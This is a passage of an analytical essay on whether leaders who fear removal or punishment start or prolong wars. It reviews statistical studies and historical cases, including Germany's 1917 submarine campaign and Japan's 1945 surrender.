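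Debs and Goemans think this explains the democratic peace, the pattern that democracies seldom fight one another. They argue that the outcome of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and that these leaders do relatively well after they lose power. Democratic leaders should therefore be more willing to make concessions, and peace should be easiest to reach when both sides have one. They also use the theory to predict which kinds of non-democratic regime are more likely to be involved in wars.

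The claim that war has little effect on democratic leaders' tenure is the part of this explanation that is hardest to reconcile with Downs and Rocke. If voters do remove leaders whose wars go badly, the democratic leader in the example is in the bottom row of the table and needs at least $40. That is still less than a leader who expects prison would accept, but only because the democratic leader would be safe after losing office.

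## Do leaders in danger of removal start more wars?

Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, studied national leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those more likely to lose office were less likely to start an international crisis. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders with little to lose took reckless risks.

### Safe leaders start more crises

Their data have one record for each leader in each year, 7,776 in all, so a decision can be matched to the person who made it. For instance, Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both held office in 1953, but Eisenhower made the decision to start a crisis with Guatemala that year. A crisis in these data begins with a threat or use of force, and many crises end without a war.

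Danger of removal may lead to conflict, but conflict may also put a leader in danger, so a simple comparison of safe and threatened leaders would mix up the two effects. To try to separate them, Chiozza and Goemans first estimated each leader's yearly risk of losing office and tendency to start a crisis from facts such as regime type, economic growth, and the leader's age and time in office. They then used the estimated risk to predict who would start a crisis, and the estimated tendency to predict who would lose office. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader will start a crisis in a given year.

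| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Leaders at low risk of removal are about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders at high risk. This contradicts both gambling for resurrection and the theory of diversionary war. It fits a rival argument by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson that leaders fight when they expect to win or when they have enough support to stay in power after a defeat.

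Chiozza and Goemans also use the result to explain why democracies start fewer crises. On average, a democratic leader has a 0.7% chance of starting one in a given year, compared with 1.4% for an autocrat. The difference disappears after controlling for the democratic leader's higher risk of losing office. In their explanation, democracies are peaceful because their leaders are insecure. Debs and Goemans later put more weight on how little those leaders suffer after losing office.

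The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The two-step method needs facts that affect a leader's risk of removal but do not directly influence the decision to start a crisis. Chiozza and Goemans's choices included the leader's age, how long leaders of that country usually last, and whether a conflict ended in victory, defeat or a draw. The outcomes are a questionable choice because many crises begin and end in the same year, so leaders who win or draw a crisis often do so in the year they started it. Leaders also have a lower risk of removal in years when they win or draw a crisis. The estimates could therefore associate safety with starting crises even if safety had no influence on the decision.

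When Chiozza and Goemans used the outcomes as direct predictors of crises, the coefficient for risk of removal halved, from −0.330 to −0.165, but remained statistically significant. So the table probably overstates the difference between safe and threatened leaders. The equations are also of little use for predicting which leader will start a crisis and when. They classify 96.5% of the records correctly, but crises are so rare that predicting "no crisis" every time would do about as well.

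### Coups and elections have opposite effects

About three-quarters of the removals that Chiozza and Goemans later counted were regular ones, through elections, term limits or resignations. A leader's overall risk of losing office therefore mostly reflects these rather than coups. If fear of a coup makes leaders more warlike and fear of losing an election makes them less so, an estimate that combines the two risks will mainly show the effect of elections.

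Their book *Leaders and International Conflict* estimates the two risks separately. It uses Archigos, a dataset that records how each leader entered and left office and what happened to them afterwards. The analysis covers 1919 to 2003, when leaders started 342 crises, and again allows for the possibility that removal and conflict affect each other.

For an average leader of a mixed regime, increasing the risk of forcible removal from 10% to 30% raises the yearly chance of starting a crisis from 8.1% to 13.6%. For an average leader of a parliamentary democracy, the same increase in the risk of regular removal cuts that chance from 1.1% to almost nothing. The theory of post-exit fate predicts both results.

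A likely coup makes a crisis about two-thirds more likely, but this adds only five or six crises per hundred years of rule by such leaders. Even at the higher risk, a leader would start no crisis in 86 years out of 100. In parliamentary democracies, the effect is about one extra crisis in 90 years. A mixed-regime leader's chance of starting a crisis is no more than about 3% a year in the 2003 estimates but 8.1% in the book, so the exact percentages seem to depend heavily on how the equations are set up.

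Analyzing the two kinds of removal separately is safe only if their risks are independent. To estimate how conflict affects the risk of a coup, Chiozza and Goemans treat leaders who lose elections as dropping out of observation, and they treat leaders ousted in coups the same way when estimating the risk of losing an election. A leader who resigns because a coup is coming violates the independence assumption, since the danger was forcible but the removal was regular.

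Chiozza and Goemans ran two kinds of statistical test for independence and concluded that the assumption holds well enough. The sample of all leaders passes both, but the results were weaker when they divided it by regime, wealth and other conditions. They write that the assumption holds in all but "a handful" of the tests of one kind, yet it fails 25 of the 64 they print, including all ten for rich countries. They also warn that this kind of test splits the data at random and can give a different answer each time.

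### Does conflict protect a leader from a coup?

One of the book's findings goes against its theory. Leaders with a higher risk of starting a conflict also had a higher risk of forcible removal. If leaders fight because war weakens their rivals at home, conflict should make forcible removal less likely.

Chiozza and Goemans's 2003 estimates had pointed the same way for removal of any kind. Among leaders at peace, those whose circumstances made a crisis very likely were 3.6 times as likely to lose office in democracies, and 6.2 times as likely in autocracies, as those whose circumstances made one unlikely. This also counts against the idea that the public rallies behind a leader when conflict threatens.

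This finding counts less against gambling for survival than against fighting for survival, because a gambler may accept a conflict that makes removal more likely on average. Conflict also may not cause the extra danger. A restless army or a disputed border might make both a crisis and a coup more likely, in which case leaders would face the danger whether or not they started a conflict.

Studies that looked directly at coups gave more support to the idea of fighting for survival. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, compared countries over time and found strong support for the premise that involvement in a dispute with another state deters coup attempts. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during long conflicts between states. They argue that such conflicts close off many of the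 ways elites plan and carry out coups.

These results need not contradict the book's, because forcible removal includes revolts and foreign invasions as well as coups. War could make a coup less likely but raise the risk that the enemy removes the leader, which is roughly what happened to Idi Amin. A low risk of coups may also lead to long conflicts, rather than result from them, if governments that trust their armies are more willing to stay in a long war.

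In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Jonathan Powell (2014) found that governments vulnerable to a coup start more disputes. The effect is weaker for governments that have done more coup-proofing, such as creating a separate force to guard the capital. A leader with that protection has less need of a foreign dispute. Coup-proofing can also make the army worse at fighting, which would make a dispute less attractive.

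Democracies are an exception in Powell's results, since those at risk of a coup are particularly likely to use their armed forces when the forces are well funded. This is compatible with the finding that democratic leaders who fear an election avoid conflict, because a coup is a different danger. It suggests that the kind of removal a leader expects is a better guide to whether they will use force than the type of regime.

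### What victory and defeat do to leaders

In the 2003 estimates, victory does help leaders stay in office. The table gives their chance of losing it in a given year.

| Regime | At peace | After a victory | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 6.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Mixed regime | 14.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Democracy | 16.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Victory roughly halves the risk of removal, while defeat makes no significant difference. Taken at face value, these figures imply that starting a crisis never raises a leader's risk of removal, so the threshold probability would be zero for everyone. Yet the typical leader starts a crisis in only about one year out of a hundred.

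This is partly because these outcomes include those of minor crises, where defeat may mean only backing down over a small matter. Leaders also choose which conflicts to enter. If those who could not survive a defeat stay out, the leaders who lose will mostly be those who could survive it.

Among 49 leaders in the Archigos data who lost a war, 25 were still in power a year later, 19 had suffered exile, prison or death, and five had lost office without punishment. The 24 who lost power make up about half the group, several times the rate for leaders at peace. Of those 24, 79% were punished, compared with about 25% of all the leaders whose removals Chiozza and Goemans counted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that losing a war makes leaders more likely to lose office and more likely to be punished if they do.

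Still, half of the defeated leaders survived, while the earlier examples assumed that none would. If defeat instead brings the average fate of these 49, the threshold for going to war falls from about 44% to about 26% for the leader who has 100 days left and expects to lose an election, and the leader who expects a coup would do better to lose a war than to stay at peace.

A leader who already faces a coup is less likely than most to survive a defeat, and probably differs from the 25 who did. The calculation shows how misleading the average fate of past losers can be as a guide to what such a leader should expect.

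In a regression covering 1,860 leaders that accounted for other differences between them, Debs and Goemans found that defeat in war multiplied a non-democratic leader's hazard of losing office by about 2.3. The hazard is the rate at which leaders still in office lose it at a given moment. A 10% yearly risk of removal would rise to a little over 20%. Defeat had no statistically significant effect for democratic leaders.

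This is weaker evidence against Downs and Rocke than it may seem. An effect can fail to reach significance because it is small or because there are too few cases, and few leaders of any kind have lost a war. The relevant test is whether defeat affects the two groups differently, and that difference was only marginally significant. Democratic leaders may also be in more danger to begin with. If defeat raised an autocrat's yearly risk of removal from 7% to 15%, the autocrat would still be a little safer than the average democratic leader at peace.

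Dividing leaders into democrats and non-democrats may hide the effect. Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that the effect of a war's outcome on a leader's tenure depends on whether people see the leader as culpable for entering the war and whether the country's institutions make the leader vulnerable to removal. Some dictators answer to colleagues who can dismiss them, and some elected leaders inherit wars that others began. An average for either type of regime therefore combines leaders with very different reasons to fear defeat.

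### Hidden plots and cautious opponents

All the estimates of danger are based on leaders' general circumstances rather than knowledge of an actual plot. In the 2003 study, Amin's risk of removal in 1978 would have depended on facts such as Uganda's type of regime, its economy and his seven years in power, but not on his quarrel with General Adrisi or the revolt that followed. Such an estimate may be about right for the average leader in similar circumstances but badly wrong for a particular one, who can be calm when the estimated risk is high or terrified when it is low.

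A general estimate of how leaders' behaviour changes with risk would mainly reflect the many leaders in moderate danger, and could miss a reversal among the few who are close to losing office. This matters most if only acute danger changes a leader's behaviour. Valenzuela Correa and Smith, for instance, expect only democratic leaders in serious danger to seek disputes.

The data also include little about the opposing country. Chiozza and Goemans acknowledge that a dataset with one record per leader and year cannot include the military balance between two countries, or whether they share a border. They therefore cannot measure the odds a leader faced. But long odds distinguish a gamble for resurrection from an ordinary war, and a leader who starts a crisis with a much weaker neighbour is hardly gambling. A direct test of the theory would examine whether threatened leaders accept worse odds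 than secure leaders do.

Opponents may also notice that a leader is in trouble and avoid a confrontation. In the earlier example, the leader who needed $60 to stay in office could get it without a fight, so a dataset of crises would not record that leader's willingness to go to war. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders become less likely to be the target of a crisis as their risk of losing office rises, as one would expect if rivals avoid desperate leaders. If so, the number of crises that threatened leaders start understates how much they would like to start one.

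That could help to explain the negative result of 2003, but it would also mean that the incentive, however real, causes few wars.

### Escalating a conflict that already exists

*Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* tests whether trouble at home could lead to aggression abroad because discontented citizens want a tougher foreign policy. It reports a survey of Chinese nationals that used the coronavirus and an economic slowdown as sources of discontent. The survey found strong effects, but no sign that they depended on domestic conditions, as this explanation requires. A leader might still start a conflict to distract a discontented public, but these results give no reason to think that discontent makes people more eager for one.

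Eastern Ukraine provides better evidence of diversion. *Diversionary Escalation*, by Wright, Sonin and colleagues, used 1.8 million conflict incidents that international monitors recorded between 2015 and 2022. It found evidence that the Russian government used separatist violence in eastern Ukraine to divert attention from unrest and opposition protests at home. Opposition protests also coincided with more inflammatory coverage of Ukraine in the Russian media.

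The study looks at escalation because, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, escalating an existing conflict is easier for a leader than starting a new one. Escalations are also far more common than new wars, so researchers have more events to study. However, the evidence comes from only one government, and it supports diversion more than gambling for resurrection. Shelling by separatists could fill the news whether or not they gained ground, so the Russian government did not need a victory to benefit from the violence.

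If other leaders do the same, counts of new crises will miss much of what threatened leaders do. The 2003 data, for example, count a leader whose country is already in a crisis as starting none that year, even if the leader escalates that crisis.

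## Do leaders who would be blamed for defeat fight on longer?

Every leader who is losing a war has to choose between settling and fighting on, whereas many leaders at peace never get a chance to gamble. If fear of removal or punishment makes leaders gamble, those who would suffer most for a defeat should take longest to accept one. To test this, Goemans compared types of regime, and later researchers looked at whether the leader was responsible for the war.

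### Regime type and the length of wars

As Goemans expected, wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when the losing side is a mixed regime. The deaths add little to the evidence, since longer wars usually kill more people.

The result probably rests on few cases, because countries seldom lose wars. The Archigos data contain only 49 leaders who lost one, under regimes of every type. If a third of them led mixed regimes, that would be about 16. A sample going back to the nineteenth century would have more, but probably only a few dozen. Germany and Russia, the central cases in Goemans's theory, also fought in the same war, so anything else that made the First World War long would make both appear to have gambled.

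Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that military and strategic conditions affect how long a war lasts more than the type of regime does. This doesn't refute Goemans, whose prediction applies only to mixed regimes that are losing, but it suggests that leaders' fears for themselves are at most a secondary reason for long wars. In research on civil wars, according to Horowitz, the two most common findings are that authoritarian governments fight shorter wars and that the type of regime makes no significant difference.

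### Germany's submarine decision

Goemans and Fey examine the weeks before Germany let its submarines sink ships without restriction, because statistics on the length of wars cannot show what leaders were thinking.

On 18 December 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked the countries at war to state their terms for peace. David Lloyd George, who had just become Britain's prime minister, demanded complete restitution, full reparation and "effectual guarantees", above all an end to the power of Prussia's military caste. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse. Germany was willing to restore Belgium, on certain conditions, if it got back its lost colonies. It also wanted a monthly payment and raw materials from Belgium, and a better border with Russia.

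Germany's rulers wanted these gains largely for domestic reasons. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officials who dominated the state were unwilling to share power with the working class. They hoped instead to reward the population with conquered land, and to avoid raising taxes by making the enemy pay for the war. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an "insufficient peace" would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could reward their people by extending the vote, and were preparing a reform that more than doubled the electorate in 1918.

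By the end of 1916, German leaders doubted that they could get such a peace by fighting as before. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. The navy argued that submarines could weaken Britain enough to make it negotiate before American help arrived. Germany's ambassador in Washington warned repeatedly that the United States would enter the war, and the generals accepted this. Hindenburg's summary of a meeting with Ludendorff and the navy's chief of staff on 8 January 1917 included the words "We count upon war with America". The Emperor and his advisers approved the submarine campaign the next day. It began on 1 February, and Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April.

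When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked where Germany would be by autumn if it did not use the submarines. The navy expected that without them, exhaustion would force Germany to beg for peace, so not gambling seemed nearly as bad as gambling and failing.

The same decision would also make sense for leaders who believed that the submarines would succeed. In the earlier example of a failing war, fighting on was good for the country when the chance of recovery was above two-thirds, so a leader who put the chance at 80% would not need a selfish motive to fight on.

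German leaders left no agreed estimate of the submarine campaign's odds of success. The navy was confident. Ludendorff said in early 1917 that he did not expect the submarines to bring Britain to its knees, but hoped that a shortage of ships would make it ready for a "sensible peace". This sounds like modest optimism rather than desperation. Bethmann Hollweg called the campaign an all-or-nothing bet, and the interior secretary, Karl Helfferich, had predicted catastrophe in August 1916.

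Some of the gloomier statements come from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the defeat. By then Ludendorff had reason to say that there had been no alternative, and Bethmann Hollweg that he had seen the danger. Hindenburg's summary and Helfferich's warning are better evidence because they date from before the decision. They show that the leaders knew how serious the consequences of failure could be, but not that they thought failure was likely.

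Goemans and Fey argue that the submarine campaign made the result of the war more uncertain without improving it on average. The documents are better evidence that it increased the uncertainty than that it failed to improve the average result. Britain was not offering a moderate peace, so the German leaders did not turn down one that the country might have preferred. The British Cabinet learned on 28 December that the campaign would probably begin in the spring, but its members were confident of eventual victory and saw no need to make concessions.

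Two other explanations fit less well. Germany had already begun unrestricted submarine warfare in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times under American pressure, so Britain was unlikely to learn anything new about Germany's resolve if it did so again. Goemans and Fey also find no sign that German leaders had become more worried that their enemies would break a peace treaty. The leaders' willingness to restore Belgium, which would have made Germany harder to defend, suggests the opposite.

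The case is therefore good evidence that fear of what a poor peace would do at home made Germany's rulers readier to take the risk, though confidence in the navy may have been enough to persuade some. It is less clear whose survival was at stake. The rulers feared for the whole social order, and so did much of the elite that could have replaced them, so the conflict of interest was mainly between the elite and the rest of the population.

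Bethmann Hollweg had a more personal reason to give way. On 20 December a member of parliament, Hans Peter Hanssen, wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose office unless he stopped opposing the submarine campaign. Bethmann Hollweg could keep his post for the time being by agreeing to the campaign, whether or not it later succeeded. This incentive differs from gambling for resurrection, although it led to the same decision.

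### Leaders who started the war and leaders who inherited it

Croco (2015) argues in *Peace at What Price?* that culpable leaders are much more likely than others to be punished at home if they fail to win. A successor from a rival party is freer to settle. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, inherited the Korean War from Harry Truman, a Democrat, and in 1953 accepted an armistice that left Korea divided.

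Suppose a leader would certainly stay in office after victory and certainly lose office after total defeat. If a culpable leader has a 10% chance of staying in office after settling, fighting on improves that chance whenever the probability of victory is above 10%. For a successor from the opposition who has a 70% chance of staying in office after a settlement, the probability of victory would have to be above 70%.

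A new leader can still be blamed for a war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, counts leaders as culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during the war and have a political connection with a culpable predecessor. Lloyd George seems to qualify, since he had been in the cabinet that took Britain into the war.

Croco's *Understanding Leader Behavior* uses data on 396 leaders of 291 states in 85 wars. If each state had one leader when it entered its war, about 105 of the 396 took over later. The analysis accounts for the enemy's war aims, the balance of forces and whether the state joined the war voluntarily. Culpable leaders were more likely than non-culpable ones to achieve a favourable outcome. When leaders lost, the public was willing to punish the culpable ones but spared the others.

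Croco also estimated what leaders do in each month of a war. The table shows the chance that a leader one year into a war will settle for a loss or a draw in a given month, using the estimates that control only for how long the war has lasted.

| Leaders compared | Culpable | Not culpable |
|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Only leaders who took over during the war | 1.7% | 4.4% |

In a given month, culpable leaders are much less likely than other leaders to settle, but only slightly more likely to win. Their chance of winning is 3.0%, compared with 2.2% for the others, and among leaders who took over during the war, culpable and non-culpable leaders have almost the same chance. Culpable leaders therefore seem to get better results largely because they refuse worse ones, which leaves more time for the war to turn in their favour.

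Leaders who were in office at the start may also have chosen wars they expected to win. The second row of the table is therefore the fairer comparison, because it includes only leaders who took over during a war. The difference in that row is even larger after controlling for military strength, war aims and the other factors. Its exact size is uncertain because only 39 of these leaders were losing their war, of whom 19 were culpable and 20 were not.

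The same data show that a country does not usually need a new leader to end a losing war. Of 103 losing leaders who had been in office since the war began, 82 were still in office when it ended. Culpability appears to delay settlements more often than it prevents them.

### Blame matters only if someone can remove the leader

A dictator may be entirely responsible for a lost war and still have nothing to fear from the defeat. In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Weeks tested their argument about culpability and vulnerability by comparing how quickly leaders involved in wars since 1945 lost office, controlling for factors such as the leader's age, economic growth and whether the leader had founded the regime.

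The result of a war affected how long culpable leaders stayed in office in democracies and in dictatorships whose institutions made the leader vulnerable to removal. It did not affect how long dictators who were harder to remove stayed in office, whether or not they were culpable.

Studies that divide leaders only by regime can miss this. In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995) used wars from 1816 to 1975 to examine how going to war affects political survival under different regimes. Debs and Goemans found that defeat endangered mainly non-democratic leaders, but results like this depend on which leaders are in the sample.

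Suppose that defeat raises the risk of removal by 30 percentage points for leaders who are both culpable and vulnerable, and doesn't change it for anyone else. If half of the defeated democratic leaders had inherited their wars and the rest were culpable and vulnerable, defeat would appear to add 15 points in democracies. If four-fifths of the defeated dictators were culpable and vulnerable, it would appear to add 24 points in dictatorships. A researcher might conclude that dictators have more to fear from defeat, although defeat added the same risk for every culpable and vulnerable leader.

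Croco and Weeks offer a way to reconcile seemingly contradictory findings. But they measure time in office, which doesn't distinguish leaders who retire safely from those who go to prison. As Goemans would expect, a vulnerable dictator may have much more to lose than a vulnerable prime minister, even if defeat raises the risk of removal equally for both.

### Rebels and governments in civil wars

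The winning side in a civil war may be able to punish the losing leader, so culpable leaders have reason to fear their opponents as well as their own supporters. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) tested the culpability argument on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars worldwide between 1980 and 2010.

Wars were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in power, and these leaders were less likely to make concessions. Their wars were more likely to end in either a major victory or a total defeat. Prorok also found that, among leaders who performed badly in the war, culpable ones were more likely to be punished after losing power, which would give them a reason to gamble.

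If leaders were taking bigger risks, we would expect these extreme outcomes. However, a leader who refuses to settle only to delay removal could produce the same pattern without trying anything bold, because a war that the two sides cannot agree to end is likely to continue until one of them wins.

Prorok's main historical case is Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA. Negotiations at Gbadolite in 1989 and agreements signed in 1991 and 1994 failed to bring lasting peace. Savimbi fought on even as his chances of victory shrank. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA made peace within weeks. Prorok argues that Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment played a critical part in the earlier failures.

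The timing fits this explanation, but UNITA was close to military defeat by 2002 and might have had to settle under any leader. The men who made peace also came from Savimbi's movement, so under Croco's rule about political connections they would probably count as culpable too and should have been reluctant to settle.

### Do countries change leaders because they already want peace?

The most obvious objection to all these results is that a country tired of war may choose a new leader to end it. Eisenhower, for example, promised during his campaign to go to Korea and seek an end to the war. If voters elected him to get peace, his lack of blame for the war may have made little difference.

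An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all countries at war want peace and settle at a rate of 5% a month, the other half settle at 2%, and neither rate depends on who leads the country. When they replace their leaders, 80% of the countries that want peace choose someone non-culpable, with no ties to the old government, compared with 20% of the others. Non-culpable successors will then settle at an average rate of 4.4% a month and culpable ones at 2.6%, so non-culpable leaders will seem 1.7 times as likely to settle even though the choice of leader has no effect.

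Selection can explain only a limited gap between the two kinds of leader. In the example, that gap can't exceed the gap between the two kinds of country, which is 2.5 to 1. Among leaders who took over during a war, Croco estimates that the odds of settling rather than fighting on were about 2.7 times as high for non-culpable leaders as for culpable ones, and about 6.6 times as high with all the controls. Selection could fairly easily account for the smaller figure, but it could account for the larger one only if countries that choose non-culpable leaders were more than six times as ready for peace to begin with.

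Croco tested the objection more directly by checking whether anything about the war predicted what kind of successor would take over. In a sample of 96, neither recent battlefield results nor the previous leader's removal because of the war had a significant effect.

This is only mildly reassuring. Other things equal, the estimates imply that about 43% of successors are culpable when the war caused the previous leader's removal, compared with about 56% when the leader left for some other reason. The difference is in the direction the objection predicts, but the 43% figure is so imprecise that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 71%. The test would also not detect a country growing tired of a war without losing battles or removing a leader over it.

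Prorok addresses the problem by matching culpable leaders with non-culpable leaders in otherwise similar circumstances. Matching accounts only for circumstances that researchers can measure, and a country's private readiness for peace is hard to measure. Researchers can also estimate the timing of leader changes and the end of wars together, in case something unmeasured causes both. According to *Leader Change Ends Wars More Often in Autocracies Than Democracies*, a summary of research by Alejandro Quiroz Flores, the link between leader change and the end of war differs sharply by type of regime. It is therefore too simple to say that new leaders generally bring peace.

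Leaders who want to settle may also be able to replace a minister instead of leaving office themselves. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortened wars that ended in defeat. They suggest that a leader can shift some of the blame to a minister and so doesn't always need to fight on to avoid punishment. The same objection applies, because a leader who has already decided to concede may appoint a new minister to negotiate. The study also did not test whether leaders who replaced their foreign minister were safer afterwards.

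Making peace can also endanger a leader who had no part in starting the war. Sudduth (2020) argues in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that when such a leader tries to negotiate with rebels, members of the ruling coalition may disagree over the terms and fear losing their privileges. They are better placed than outsiders to organise a coup. A new leader who escapes blame for the war may therefore still have reason to continue it if the people who would lose from a settlement control the army.

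## Did fear for their own fate make Japan's leaders delay surrender in 1945?

In Japan in 1945, the officers who stood to lose most from peace controlled the army. By July, according to Bix (2005) in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy*, the country had virtually no oil, and bombing had wrecked all or part of 64 cities. But its leaders fought on until mid-August. Several of them kept diaries, and American interrogators questioned others after the war, so there is unusually good evidence of how they thought about defeat.

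### From Konoe's warning to the emperor's broadcast

On 14 February, Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, urged Emperor Hirohito to end the war. In the *Konoe Memorial*, Konoe (1945) called defeat inevitable. He did not think defeat alone would endanger the *kokutai*, or national polity (a vague term for the Japanese state with the emperor at its head), because British and American public opinion was not demanding changes to it. He was more afraid of a communist revolution, which he thought more likely the longer the war lasted. He blamed a clique of army officers who no longer expected to win "but insist on resisting the enemies in order to save face", and asked the emperor to purge them.

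The emperor did not take this advice. Bix argues that the emperor had hoped for months that one last decisive battle would get Japan a better peace. By June the Americans had won on Okinawa, and the army wanted to fight that battle on the home islands instead. Shoji's *The Japanese Termination of War in WW II* describes how a conference on 8 June narrowed Japan's war aims to preserving the national polity and defending the homeland. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, hoped to save the throne by negotiating before an invasion, while the army thought only a heavy blow against the invaders could save it.

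The emperor lost faith in the army's plan during June. He heard that the forces in Manchuria had enough ammunition for only one battle, that the boats for suicide attacks ran on used car engines, and that workers were making shovels out of iron from American bombs. On 22 June he asked the Supreme War Council, a group of six ministers and chiefs of staff, for concrete plans to end the war. The government decided to seek mediation by the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, and in July it chose Konoe as its envoy. But the ministers could not agree on terms to offer, and Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, warned them that the approach was hopeless without terms.

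The United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July. It demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, an Allied occupation, and "stern justice" for war criminals, but did not mention the emperor. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would ignore the declaration, using a word that can also mean "no comment".

The surrender followed within three weeks. The table is based mainly on documents Burr collected in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

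| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | An atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima and immediately kills at least 70,000 people. |
| 9 August | Soviet forces invade Manchuria before dawn. The Supreme War Council meets and cannot agree on terms. A second atomic bomb destroys much of Nagasaki. |
| 10 August | In the early hours, the emperor decides to accept the Potsdam terms if they leave his prerogatives intact. |
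| 12 August | The American reply reaches Tokyo. It puts the emperor's authority under an Allied commander. |
| 14 August | The emperor tells his ministers to accept the reply. That night, army officers try to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender speech. |
| 15 August | The army minister, Korechika Anami, kills himself. Japanese radio broadcasts the speech. |

### What the four conditions protected

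On 9 August, all six members of the council wanted to preserve the imperial throne. Suzuki, Togo and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, would have accepted the Potsdam terms on that condition alone. Anami and the two chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu of the army and Soemu Toyoda of the navy, also demanded that Japan disarm its own forces, that the Allies not occupy the country, and that Japanese courts try any war criminals.

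The demand that Japan hold its own war crimes trials was the one most closely tied to the leaders' personal safety, since a Japanese court would probably have been more lenient with Japanese generals than an Allied one. Such trials would also have protected the regime. Japan had fought the war in the emperor's name and under his supreme command, so an Allied court that tried his generals might have gone on to try him.

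Keeping foreign troops out was the condition that most obviously served the national interest, because few countries would willingly accept an occupation. The other conditions also depended on it, since an occupying army could arrest suspects and abolish the throne, whatever the Allies had promised.

Disarming its own troops would have spared the army a humiliation. It might also have saved lives, because soldiers taught never to surrender might have fought an enemy who tried to disarm them. It would also have eased a commitment problem by letting the generals keep some men armed until they saw whether the Allies honoured the other terms.

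Everyone supported the condition that the national polity be preserved, but they disagreed about what it meant. According to Bix, the heads of the army and navy equated the national polity with the emperor's right of supreme command, through which they controlled the armed forces. For Hirohito it included his own place on the throne. Togo's wording would have protected only the emperor and the imperial house, a condition that a constitutional monarchy could have met. Hirohito instead accepted wording by Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist, that protected all the emperor's prerogatives "as a sovereign ruler".

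On 10 August the emperor gave up the three surrender conditions that would have protected his generals and kept a broad version of the one that protected himself. We would expect this of a ruler who cared most about his own position. But he may also have thought, like Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army staff, that the Allies would never accept the three he gave up.

### The bomb, the Soviet Union and the fate of the throne

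Historians disagree about why the leaders surrendered when they did. Sadao Asada argued in 1998 that the atomic bomb shocked them most, because it was a surprise and threatened the Japanese people with extinction. Richard Frank, whose book on the surrender came out in 1999, also considers the bomb more important than Soviet entry. In his view, the army hoped to make an invasion so costly that the Americans would offer better terms, and the bomb made it seem that the Americans might not need to invade.

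Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, disagrees with both. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Togo sent another urgent telegram asking for Moscow's answer, and the council did not meet until the 9th, after the Soviet Union had attacked. The army kept preparing to resist an invasion even after Nagasaki. But its plans relied on Soviet neutrality, and the Soviet attack ended both that neutrality and the hope of mediation. Frank replies that the army had already written off Manchuria, so losing it did not affect the defence of the home islands.

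Asada's best evidence is a conversation on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, in which the emperor told Togo that the new weapon made it ever harder to continue the war and that he wanted it over soon. Asada takes this to mean accepting the Potsdam terms. Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, points out that the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014, put the conversation at 4:40 in the afternoon, not in the morning as an earlier record had it. At noon, a telegram had arrived with the news that the Soviet foreign minister would see Sato that night. The emperor and Togo may therefore still have been planning to end the war through Moscow. (At the meeting, Sato received a declaration of war.)

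This weakens Asada's case, but it doesn't show that the bomb was unimportant. Suzuki's secretary was already arranging a council meeting for 9 August when the Soviet Union attacked, and nobody knows what the council would have decided if Moscow had refused to mediate without invading. Chijiwa thinks the loss of the mediator was the critical blow, which could also have happened without an invasion.

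The leaders' public explanations are little help in establishing why they surrendered. The emperor mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet attack in his speech of 15 August, and the Soviet attack but not the bomb in his message to the armed forces two days later. He seems to have given each audience the reason he thought it would find easier to accept.

Asada, Frank and Hasegawa mainly disagree about which event changed the leaders' minds. Bix argues that the emperor and his court put the survival of their own system of rule ahead of the population's safety. In his account, they delayed while they thought waiting might protect that system, and surrendered when waiting became more dangerous. His argument is about the leaders' motives, so it could be right whichever event mattered most.

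An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the emperor values keeping the throne at 100 and losing it at 0. Surrendering to the Americans at once gives him an even chance of keeping it, which is worth 50. If he holds out and gets a better deal, he is sure to keep the throne. If he fails to get one, he can still surrender to the Americans on slightly worse terms, worth 45. Holding out is then the better choice if the chance of a better deal is above about 9%. If the Soviet Union enters the war, failure could mean a Soviet occupation or a revolution, and might be worth only 10. The chance of a better deal would then have to be above about 44%, and Soviet entry also makes such a deal less likely.

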